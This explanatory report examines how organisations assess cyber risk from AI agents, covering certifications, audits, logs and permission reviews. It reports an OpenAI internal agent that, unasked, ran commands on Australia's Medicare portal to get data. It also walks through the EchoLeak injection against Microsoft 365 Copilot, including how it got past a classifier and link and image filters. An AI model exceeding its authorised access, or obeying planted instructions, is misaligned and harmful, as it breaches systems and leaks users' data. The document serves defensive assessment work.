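# Assessing the cybersecurity risk of agentic AI systems: methods and their limits

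## What AI agents change about cyber risk

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, a system that reads incoming mail, decides which messages need an answer and sends the answers is an agent, whereas a chatbot that drafts a reply for an employee to send is not. Companies and public bodies now connect agents to email, files, source code and payment systems, and their boards, insurers and auditors have to judge how much cyber risk this creates. Cyber risk here means how likely the organisation is to lose data, money or working time through its computer systems, or to have to compensate others, and how large the loss would be.

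Cyber risk assessors already read certificates, review permissions, commission penetration tests (authorised, time-limited attempts to break into a system to find exploitable weaknesses), estimate losses and arrange insurance. These methods were developed for software that follows its code and employees who answer for their decisions, and an AI agent is only a little like either.

### The parts of an agent and the course of one task

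In this invented example, a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads a supplier mailbox that receives 40,000 external messages a year. It can look up contracts, change suppliers' bank details, send email and release payments of up to $120,000 each without approval.

The agent is built around a large language model, a program trained to continue text. The company gives it instructions, for instance that every invoice must match a contract before payment. Its tools are functions it can call to search the mailbox, look up a contract, edit a supplier's record, send email and release a payment. Its memory holds notes from earlier tasks, which might record that one supplier always bills in two instalments. Its data sources are the mailbox and the contract archive. The tools use credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) to log in to the bank and the accounting system. An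 ordinary program connects these parts.

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for $48,000. The program combines the company's instructions, descriptions of the tools, any relevant notes and the email into one text and feeds it to the model. The model outputs a structured text request to look up the supplier's contract. The program carries out the lookup with the company's credentials and adds the result to the text. The model runs again on the longer text and outputs a request to release the payment, which the program also carries out. A third run produces the confirmation email. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as a continuous loop of planning, acting and reflecting.

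The model in an AI agent only produces text. A program acts on that text, for example by contacting a bank, using whatever access the program has. Everything the agent has read during the task, including what strangers wrote, is part of the text that determines the next step.

Lazer and colleagues also sort AI systems into five levels of autonomy, from zero (one request, one response) to four (continuous planning, acting and learning). The invoice agent is at about level three, where a system plans and acts with little oversight.

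### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an attack called SQL injection, an attacker could type a database command into the "name" field of a web form, and a carelessly written site would execute it. Engineers can reliably prevent this by having the program send the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

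A language model receives the company's instructions, the supplier's email and the contract through one channel, as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and any of them can influence its output. Developers mark the different parts and train models to give the operator's text priority. This makes a model less likely to follow stray instructions, but it is a learned tendency that no software rule enforces. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) states that models treat all the content of a prompt as potential instructions, and that free-form language does not allow the strict checks engineers apply to structured input.

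The invoice agent has another problem, which better markers would not fix. Suppliers' emails are full of legitimate requests, such as to pay by the thirtieth, use a new account or resend the payment advice, and the company bought the agent to act on them. Whether a request is legitimate or fraudulent depends on who is entitled to make it, which the agent can rarely tell from the wording alone.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that overrides the behaviour the operator intended. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the agent's input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in content the agent reads, such as an email or web page. Attacking the invoice agent directly would require access to the company's internal interface, while an indirect attack could be sent to an email address that every supplier has. If the attack works, the agent becomes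 a "confused deputy", known in security as a program with high privileges that an outsider induces to use them on the outsider's behalf. How often it works depends on the model, the defences and the number of attempts, so a success rate reported without these details is hard to interpret.

### Three routes to loss

An attacker can steer an AI agent, or can steal a credential or compromise a component without manipulating the model. The agent can also do damage while pursuing its own task, with no attacker involved.

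The best-documented case of steering is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at the company Aim Security found it in January 2025. Its public vulnerability number is CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack step by step. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence. Because the text appears to address the human recipient, it gets past the classifier that Microsoft had installed to catch injections. When the employee later asks Copilot about some internal matter, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own documents. The email's instructions cause Copilot to write sensitive details into the web address of an image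 in its answer. The chat window loads images automatically, and its request for this one sends the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

Two more defences failed. Microsoft's software stripped external links from Copilot's answers, but missed links written in an alternative format. The software also blocked images from unapproved domains, but the attack bypassed this by sending the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.

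Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production system. The word "weaponized" needs some caution, because there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real customer. By their own timeline, Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, before the details came out on 11 June. EchoLeak therefore shows that the attack was possible against a widely used product with several layers of defence, but not how often such attacks happen.

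Copilot could not send email on its own, which may be the most useful detail for an assessor. A list of its permissions would have shown an assistant that reads and answers, yet the data could still leave when an image was displayed. An attacker would not need that workaround with the invoice agent, which has one tool for sending email and another for sending money.

The Australian case had no attacker. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According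 to OpenAI's later notice to the agency in charge, the agent found that it could run commands on the server through the portal's public reporting page without logging in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government had found none either, though investigations were still under way at the time.

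Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September that the portal's archived code sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. If so, the agent may not have hacked the portal, but only gone where the site directed it. The documents tabled in November make this harder to sustain, because OpenAI's notice describes commands that the server executed, and the agency's security team confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September. The two accounts are partly compatible, since an open entrance would explain why the agent needed no password, though not why the server executed its commands. When Martin wrote, neither side had released the agent's activity logs, so the account of the precise technique rests largely on OpenAI's description.

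No one had asked the agent to break in. According to the prime minister's account, as relayed by Coker, it tried different techniques to get the information it was seeking, and one of them worked. The incident does not appear to be isolated. Martin cites an analysis by the research lab Transluce that linked similar agents to attack techniques against several other websites, also during routine data retrieval. However, the agent was internal and lacked the normal safeguards, so its behavior is poor evidence of how often a commercial product would do this.

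Detection was slow. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review, and the company notified the agency on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the event. The data were of little consequence, but the incident drew a strong political response. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

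The invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an employee tells it to clear all overdue invoices by the end of the month, and the contract archive is down. Without any instruction from an outsider, the agent might pay based on the invoices alone, or edit a supplier's record until the details match.

In the Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025, the thieves stole credentials and did not need to manipulate a model. Drift is Salesloft's AI chat assistant for sales, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. These connections use OAuth tokens, credentials that let one application act inside another without a password. According to the company's account in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June 2025. From there the intruder reached Drift's cloud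 environment and took the customers' tokens.

According to Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thief exported large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that would open further systems. The thief also used tokens for a separate email connection to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports Larsen's figure of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

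SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) locates the customers' exposure on Salesloft's side, where the tokens were, and the attacker exploited no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. A trust boundary is the point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Each customer that switched on Drift moved its trust boundary into another company's cloud, though most probably saw only an approved app. After Salesloft published its findings, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were in the cloud environment.

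Of these cases, only Drift involved confirmed theft from a large number of organisations, and it was also the most conventional. Any connected application that holds tokens for its customers could fail in the same way. An assessor who spends the whole budget on prompt injection would miss it. Agents do increase the exposure, because an agent needs a credential for every system it works in. An attacker who steals the invoice agent's payment credential doesn't need to trick the agent with an email.

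### Where ordinary assessment weakens

Assessors are used to testing a function once and treating the result as settled. This is mostly reasonable with conventional software, because the same input tends to give the same output. A language model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, so two runs on the same invoice can differ, and a small difference at the first step changes the text that every later step depends on. Developers can reduce the randomness, but live messages will still differ from the test messages. Lazer and colleagues observe that behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit as autonomy rises. Assessors need to measure each agent's variability directly. If the invoice agent mishandles one message in a thousand, a demonstration with twenty messages would almost certainly go well, but a year's mail would produce about forty errors. Agents may even change their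 behaviour during an evaluation, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance of May 2026 from agencies in five countries.

Agents also undermine a second habit, assessing a version and relying on the findings until the next release, because an agent can change without any release by the company that uses it. The model's supplier may replace or retrain the model. An administrator may add a tool or edit a sentence of the instructions, and either can alter how the agent handles every message. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak was a benign example. The company changed Copilot on its own servers and customers had to do nothing, so any assessment of Copilot from that April described a system that had changed by June. Suppliers can also deliver harmful changes without customers noticing.

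Much security monitoring and insurance wording is based on the assumption that harm begins with unauthorized access. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) points out that agents can cause losses through access their owners deliberately gave them, with no conventional security event. If a forged email persuades the invoice agent to change a supplier's bank details and pay $90,000 into the new account, the log will show the right credential, a permitted tool and an amount under the limit, but not the payment's purpose, which is the only thing wrong with it.

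### The questions an assessment must answer

An account of what can go wrong has to cover all three routes and describe events precisely enough for someone to test or price them. For example, "An outsider's email causes the agent to replace a supplier's bank details and release a payment" is precise enough, while "The agent is compromised" is too vague.

The 40,000 messages a year are the number of opportunities for an attacker or an error, not a measure of how likely this is. The existence of EchoLeak doesn't measure that likelihood either.

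Assessors use "blast radius" to mean the most damage that can follow if one component is compromised or misbehaves. The invoice agent's $120,000 limit applies only to each payment. Its blast radius also depends on how many payments could go out before anyone noticed, and on what else the agent might send or alter in the meantime.

For every claim about the agent, an assessor should be able to name the supporting document, test or log, its date, and the version of the model, instructions and tools it describes.

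## What certificates and audit reports show

Suppose the company bought the invoice agent from a software vendor, which rents the language model inside it from a model provider. When an assessor asks how secure the agent is, the vendor sends certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, along with a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Each certificate is a page or two long. The SOC 2 report is much longer, with the auditor's tests and results near the end.

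A certification is a statement by a certifying body that an organisation, system or product meets a published standard within a stated scope. An attestation is an auditor's opinion on whether management's description of a system and its controls is fair, either on a specific date or over a period. SOC 2 is an attestation, although vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

### How auditors reach an opinion

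An auditor starts from criteria, a published list of what ought to be true. The audit's scope sets which products, offices and systems the auditor checks against that list, and its period sets the dates covered. One criterion might be that someone approves every change to the live software before release. If the vendor made 600 changes in a year, the auditor might sample 25 and ask for the approval record for each.

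If 24 records turn up and one is missing, the missing record is an exception. The auditor asks why it happened and whether another control would have caught a bad change, then decides whether the vendor met the criterion anyway. If so, the opinion is unqualified and the exception appears only in the detailed results. If not, the auditor qualifies the opinion and explains what failed. In serious cases the auditor gives an adverse opinion, or declines to give any opinion for lack of evidence. Anyone who reads only the opinion letter will miss the exceptions that the auditor judged tolerable.

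All of this evidence concerns approvals. An auditor can complete the procedure without sending the agent an email, and the 25 records provide little information about how the agent handles the 40,000 messages it receives in a year.

### What each document covers

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections through which an organisation manages its security. The 2022 edition has an annex of 93 reference controls. The organisation chooses the ones it needs and records its reasons in a "statement of applicability". An assessor should request this statement because the certificate gives little more than the scope. ISO does not issue certificates. A certification body audits the organisation, issues a certificate for three years and returns at least once a year for a shorter check.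 The annex covers security testing during development, but the auditor is not required to test the organisation's systems by attacking them.

ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, applies the same approach to AI management. An organisation must assess the impact of its AI systems and treat the risks it finds. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, point out that such obligations depend on measurable criteria but give limited guidance on how to derive them. A vendor could therefore hold the certificate while selling an agent that outsiders can easily fool, as long as the vendor had assessed the risk, decided what to do about it and carried out that decision.

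SOC 2 is run by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and an accounting firm does the examination. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often twelve months. Every SOC 2 report addresses security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes transactions completely, accurately and with authorisation, so if a report on a payment agent omits it, it is worth asking why. The criteria list penetration testing as one way for a vendor to evaluate its controls, but do not require it.

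AIUC-1 is the only one of these standards written for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Fini, a software vendor, writes in *What Is the AIUC-1 Standard?* that AIUC-1 certifies the agent as a product, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover it through the organisation that builds it. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, external auditors accredited by AIUC assess the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

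The 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has about fifty requirements. B001 calls for adversarial testing at least quarterly, including prompt injection and simulated malicious use of tools. D004 calls for outside experts to test every three months whether the agent's tool calls can execute unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, says that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate.

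"Thousands" of prompts is hard to interpret without knowing what the prompts tried to achieve and how many succeeded. Under the published requirements, the vendor must test, document the results and assign someone to fix the problems found. The requirements set no maximum attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal). An assessor should ask for the measured rate and a list of unresolved findings.

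The standard also ranks its controls as "should" or "may". Under D003, on unsafe tool calls, a vendor should restrict the agent to approved functions, check the parameters of each call and enforce transaction caps. Human approval of sensitive operations is ranked only as "may". The invoice agent, which releases payments of up to $120,000 without approval, could probably satisfy D003 without changes, because the $120,000 limit is a transaction cap.

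| Document | Subject | Examiner | Frequency | Attack test required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Security management system | Certification body | Three-year cycle, with checks at least yearly | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AI management system | Certification body | Three-year cycle, with checks at least yearly | No |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Design of controls at one date | Accounting firm | Once per report | No |
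| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Design and operation of controls over a period | Accounting firm | Usually yearly | No |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An agent and the controls around it | Accredited auditor for controls, AIUC for tests | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | Yes |

### Newer schemes for agents

AIUC-1 gained institutional backing in 2026. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that keeps a public registry of cloud providers' security documents, announced that listed companies could display an AIUC-1 mark there. The mark makes a certificate easier to find but involves no further examination. In October, the AICPA partnered with AIUC. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's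 New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examinations. A customer still has to check that both examinations cover the same product.

The closest real counterpart to the invoice agent came a month later. On 18 November, the accounting software company BlackLine announced that it was the first agentic financial operations platform to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). If that is right, nobody can yet compare the losses of certified and uncertified agents in this line of business.

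BSI, the British standards body, offers AIUC-1 through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* and has also launched its own schemes, which are less specific to agents. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) says they cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models and product risk management. A language model can perform well in such an assessment and still be used in an agent with excessive access.

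The US standards agency NIST proposed "control overlays" for AI in August 2025. An overlay selects and adapts controls from NIST's general security catalogue for a particular kind of system, and the proposal included separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. Organisations can work from these lists, but the overlays don't come with a certificate. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no direct certification path either. An assessor should therefore ask who checked a vendor's claim that its agent is "NIST-aligned".

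### Reading the report on the invoice agent

Suppose the company reads the vendor's SOC 2 Type 2 report in December. The report covers the twelve months to 30 June 2026 and gives an unqualified opinion.

The system description matters more than any test result because the auditor's tests apply only to what it includes. It might describe an "accounts payable platform" that the vendor sold for years before adding an agent. If the description omits the agent, the report provides no assurance about it. Zeltser, a security executive, advises buyers of AIUC-1-certified products to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered, and the advice applies equally to SOC 2. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* direct auditors to confirm that AI features and third-party dependencies are in scope.

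One such dependency is the model provider. A vendor can "carve out" a subcontractor, which means that the auditor does not test the subcontractor's controls and the report only lists the ones the vendor relies on. Most of the invoice agent's decisions come from the model, which is in the carved-out part. The obvious next step is to get the provider's own report, but auditors can end up relying on one another's reports. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* include reviewing a provider's existing SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 reports as an audit step.

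The report also lists controls that the vendor leaves to its customers, under the heading "complementary user entity controls". These might include restricting who can edit the agent's instructions and having a second person confirm any change to a supplier's bank details. The company has no such confirmation step, because its agent changes bank details by itself. The vendor's auditor gave a clean opinion on the assumption that customers had these controls in place, and had no reason to notice that this company lacked one, because the examination did not cover customers' controls.

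Five months have also passed since the report's period ended. Vendors often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing material has changed. The auditor does not check this letter. If the vendor moved to a new model in August and introduced the tool for editing bank details in October, the report describes a different agent. AIUC lists both kinds of change among those that should trigger a reassessment, along with changes to prompts, permissions, memory and transaction authority. The AIUC-1 certificate may be more current, but only if the vendor can produce the latest quarterly test, because the certificate itself, as Zeltser notes, reflects the annual audit.

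After reading the file, the assessor can write that the vendor had a procedure for approving software changes and, with one exception, followed it for the sampled changes in the year to June 2026. The assessor can't conclude from the file that this agent, with the tools and permissions the company has given it, resists malicious instructions in an outsider's email. AIUC, which earns money from certificates, concedes that provider-level certifications "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a customer has configured and controlled a particular use properly.

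A system can have a required safeguard and still fail when tested, as an example from Galdon Clavell and colleagues at the audit firm Eticas shows. They traced a requirement to prevent leakage of personal data, found in AIUC-1 and several other frameworks, to published tests of GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers placed email addresses in the model's input and then tried to extract them. The model revealed the addresses in 0 per cent of trials when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, 51 per cent when it contained one, and 84 per cent when it contained three. An auditor who only confirmed that a safeguard existed, or tried only the simplest request, would have passed the model. Eticas grades such a system by its worst result, because an average would understate the failure. The model is long out of date, so a buyer cannot use these rates to judge current products.

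Vendors also use "third-party assessed" for two different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, separates assessments that check how a developer ran its own tests from assessments that apply independent methods. In the first kind, an outside expert may find the vendor's test report well reasoned without ever attacking the agent.

### The case for certification

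Without common standards, every customer would send its own questionnaire and every vendor would answer in its own terms. A shared list of controls lets customers roughly compare vendors. A yearly audit also gets people to do dull work that would otherwise lapse, such as the quarterly access reviews in AIUC-1. A contract can require the vendor to keep its certificate and report changes, and insurers can make meeting a standard a condition of cover.

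Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that when electricity brought new hazards, property insurers paid for standards and certification of electrical equipment. Trout, a research fellow at AIUC, also argues that certificates help young vendors win the trust of wary corporate clients, but accepts that verification could become box-ticking. The electrical precedent is encouraging but inexact, because a kettle is much the same in a kitchen as in a test laboratory, whereas each customer gives an agent different instructions, data and permissions.

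The certificates are therefore a reasonable entry requirement for the invoice agent. A vendor that cannot show who approves its software changes is unlikely to manage an agent well. The assessor can check this cheaply before paying for any attack tests.

### Who chooses the scope and who pays

Critics of certification object that the audited company sets the scope of its own audit. This is true of ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, and Zeltser finds that AIUC-1 gives vendors even more discretion because it does not define "AI agent" and so lets them decide what counts as one. A careful reader of the certificate or report can deal with much of this problem by comparing the stated scope with the product on offer, but a customer who sees only a logo on a website has no stated scope to compare.

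The conflict of interest over payment is harder to deal with, because the vendor usually selects and pays the auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC's conflicts are more complicated. According to Zeltser, the company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes possible. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff also help a vendor close gaps in its controls before testing begins, so the company judges work it helped to do.

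Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit their own insurance business. That gives AIUC a real incentive to certify carefully, and ordinary auditors have nothing quite like it. But the incentive depends on AIUC's share of the losses, so it is weaker when a certified vendor buys no cover from AIUC or when another insurer carries the risk. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers can itself produce "correlated false confidence".

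Changing who pays the auditor would not solve every problem with audits. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria, which are who controls the auditor, how few technical components the auditor's AI shares with the audited AI, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the grade for the whole audit, because a failure on any one criterion can produce an undeserved favorable opinion.

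Ghanem and Al-Bander consider an agent that matches invoices with orders and delivery receipts. A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that makes the agent suppress a warning. Internal auditors recheck the work using a second agent built on the same family of models. They assume that each agent misses 10 per cent of faults, that 90 per cent of those misses have a cause shared by both agents, and that the internal team reports 60 per cent of what the second agent finds. On these assumptions, the second agent catches about 10 per cent of the faults the first one missed, and the team reports 5.9 per cent of those missed faults.

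An outside firm using the same model family raises the figure only to 8.9 per cent. An in-house team with different technology and better-protected records reaches 51.6 per cent, or 30.6 per cent if the technology helps less than assumed. Nobody has measured these inputs for real audits of agents, and the results depend mostly on the assumed 90 per cent overlap. The 5.9 per cent figure alone ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent when the paper varies two of the inputs. Still, the general point is plausible and easy to act on. If the company's internal auditors check the invoice agent with another AI model, they should add an ordinary program that compares each payee's account with a bank record confirmed outside the agent, because an email that fools both models will not affect that comparison.

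Auditors' own tools also deserve some scrutiny. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

### Standards that lag the technology

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023, before companies widely gave agents access to payments. Its wording is general enough to cover newer systems, since "assess the impact" applies to any system, but the auditor has to work out what an agent needs.

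AIUC updates its standard every quarter, but in the July 2026 release it still suggests a 2023 edition of NIST's classification of attacks as a starting point for testing, while its own submission that month cites the 2025 edition. Frequent updates also make certificates less comparable, because two vendors certified a year apart may have met different requirements. An assessor should record which release of the standard a vendor was certified against, as well as the certification date.

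### What auditors can verify from logs

An auditor who doubts a transaction in conventional software can run it again. This works poorly for an agent. If the invoice agent paid $90,000 into a fraudster's account after reading a forged email, the same email might fail on the next attempt, and the vendor may have replaced the model since.

The auditor can still check much of the original event. They can match the logged payment to the bank statement, find the earlier change to the supplier's bank details, and retrieve the email that the agent read just before making that change. The supplier can confirm by telephone whether the account is theirs. The program around the model follows fixed rules, so the auditor can also retest those rules exactly. For example, they can request a payment of $130,000 in a test environment and confirm that the program refuses it.

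AIUC recommends keeping inputs and outputs, retrieved content, each tool call with its parameters and result, the identities and permissions used, human approvals, and the consequences of each action. If the vendor kept the tool calls but discarded the emails, the auditor would see a valid change to the account number followed by a valid payment, but could not tell from the log where the new number came from.

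Many models can also produce an explanation of their reasoning, but AIUC advises treating it as unverified because it may not match the process that produced the action. An auditor can establish what the agent read and did, but cannot be confident about why it acted or how often it would do the same again.

Internal auditors can compare the vendor's log with the company's own mail server, accounting system and bank records, while the vendor's external auditor normally sees only the vendor's records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* call for an independent assessment at least once a year, covering third-party services and carried out by people whom the managers of the AI systems do not control.

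A log is also only as trustworthy as whoever can edit it. Ghanem and Al-Bander place the agent's own account of its work at the bottom of their scale. Logs that the provider controls are better because the agent cannot rewrite them, but an operator or the provider still can. The next improvement is to compute a digest, a short code that depends on every record so far, and regularly send it to an outside party. If anyone later alters a record, the recomputed digest will not match the one sent earlier. A provider could still invent a record before logging it. Preventing that takes special hardware that can prove which program produced the record.

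Under AIUC-1, a vendor should log inputs, processing steps and outputs and track all tool calls, but logging full execution chains and using tamper-evident storage are optional. A company that leaves all logging to its vendor may therefore have to rely on the vendor's account of a disputed payment, much as outsiders relied on OpenAI's account after the Medicare incident. Contractual access to the logs, and a copy stored outside the vendor's control, would reduce that dependence.

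Tamper-proof records can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification service that recorded digests of the content at 3,413 web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of their content, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the tool's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The digests were correct, but only for the content the tool had read. Similarly, a log that kept only the first 2,000 characters of each email could be intact and still omit an instruction at the bottom. Auditors therefore need to know what the log leaves out as well as who can change it.

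### The EU's cybersecurity duty

The EU's AI Act turns some of these expectations into law for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires such systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter the system's behaviour. Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* argues that only adversarial testing can show this resilience, since policies only describe intent. Synack sells such testing, but its argument is sound up to a point. The Act requires the result and leaves most of the method to technical standards. Article 12 requires automatic logging, though Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that it does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

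These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the EU adopted in June 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The invoice agent probably falls outside both groups, because paying suppliers is not among the listed uses. If the vendor adapted the same agent to screen job applicants, Article 15 would apply to it from December 2027. Even then, the customer might not receive an outside opinion, because Article 43 lets providers assess their own conformity for most of the listed uses, including recruitment, and reserves examination by an independent body for a smaller group.

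## Reviewing an agent's permissions

A permission review establishes what an agent can do inside the company that uses it, which the vendor's certificates and audit reports don't show. It covers the agent's effective permissions, which are everything it can do regardless of what its documentation says, including through inherited roles, stored credentials and other agents it can instruct. The reviewer judges these permissions against least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires.

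Agents often have more access than they need. Many use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a separate program, the tool server, holds the credentials and carries out the agent's requests. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public tool servers for databases. For 207 of them (81.5 per cent), the setup material recommended a more powerful class of access than the code appeared to use. For 47, it recommended complete control of the database, though 31 of those only read and added records. These figures describe what developers recommend, and a careful company may grant less.

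The review has eight steps:

1. List every agent and its owner.
2. List each agent's identities, credentials and tools.
3. Work out its effective permissions.
4. Mark each action as read, write, send or spend, and as reversible or not.
5. Compare each action with what the task needs.
6. Remove the action, cap it or add approval.
7. Test that the limits hold.
8. Set a date for repeating the review.

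### Listing agents, credentials and tools

An agent's owner is a named person who can say what the agent is for and has the authority to switch it off. Asking departments for a list of their agents will miss some, because staff connect their own and suppliers add them to existing software, so the reviewer should also check which applications can access email, files and accounts, and which programs can log in to the bank. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that is not in the registry.

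The list should record which system each credential opens, where the company stores it, who else uses it and when it expires. Ma and colleagues found working passwords or complete database logins written into the published code of 46 of their 254 tool servers. Anyone who can read that code can use those credentials without going through the agent.

An agent can have its own identity or act with the identity of the user who gives it a task. An agent acting with a user's identity can't do anything the user can't, but it can usually do everything the user can, and the logs may not show which of them acted. If the agent has its own identity, the company can narrow or revoke its access without affecting an employee, and can see which actions were the agent's.

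An agent with a separate identity may become a confused deputy, which people use to do things they have no right to do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. To prevent this, the program that carries out the request has to check the requester's rights as well as the agent's.

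The invoice agent works from a mailbox with no employee present, so it needs its own identity. Anyone who can email that mailbox can make requests of the agent, and most of these people have no rights in the company's systems.

Credentials also differ in how long they last. A standing credential works until someone revokes it, as the stolen Drift tokens did, whereas a short-lived one expires after minutes or hours and the program must request another. A thief who copies a short-lived credential therefore has little time to use it. But short-lived credentials do not stop an attacker who steers the agent by email, because the program will obtain a new credential for the fraudulent payment just as it would for a real one.

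Another choice is when to check authorisation. A check at start-up is simple, but its result can become outdated while the agent is running. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed 6,137 tool servers and found missing, cached or reused authorisation in 46.4 per cent. In the cached cases, one legitimate program obtains access, and the server then accepts requests from other programs without checking their identity.

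Checking every call prevents this and need not be slow. Ma and colleagues built a system that assigns each tool server a maximum permission level (read only, write or administer) and blocks any database command that exceeds it. This added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6 per cent. For the invoice agent, the check should run on each payment and cover the payee, the amount and the total already paid that day.

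### Working out what the agent can in fact do

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the set of pairs of operations and resources that the agent can cause a system to act on, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. This format suits a review because it produces entries specific enough to judge, such as "change the bank details of any supplier" rather than "access to the accounting system".

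Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. If the user logs in with a common older type of token, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in all of the user's repositories. They cite a report that instructions planted in a public repository steered such an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing the contents.

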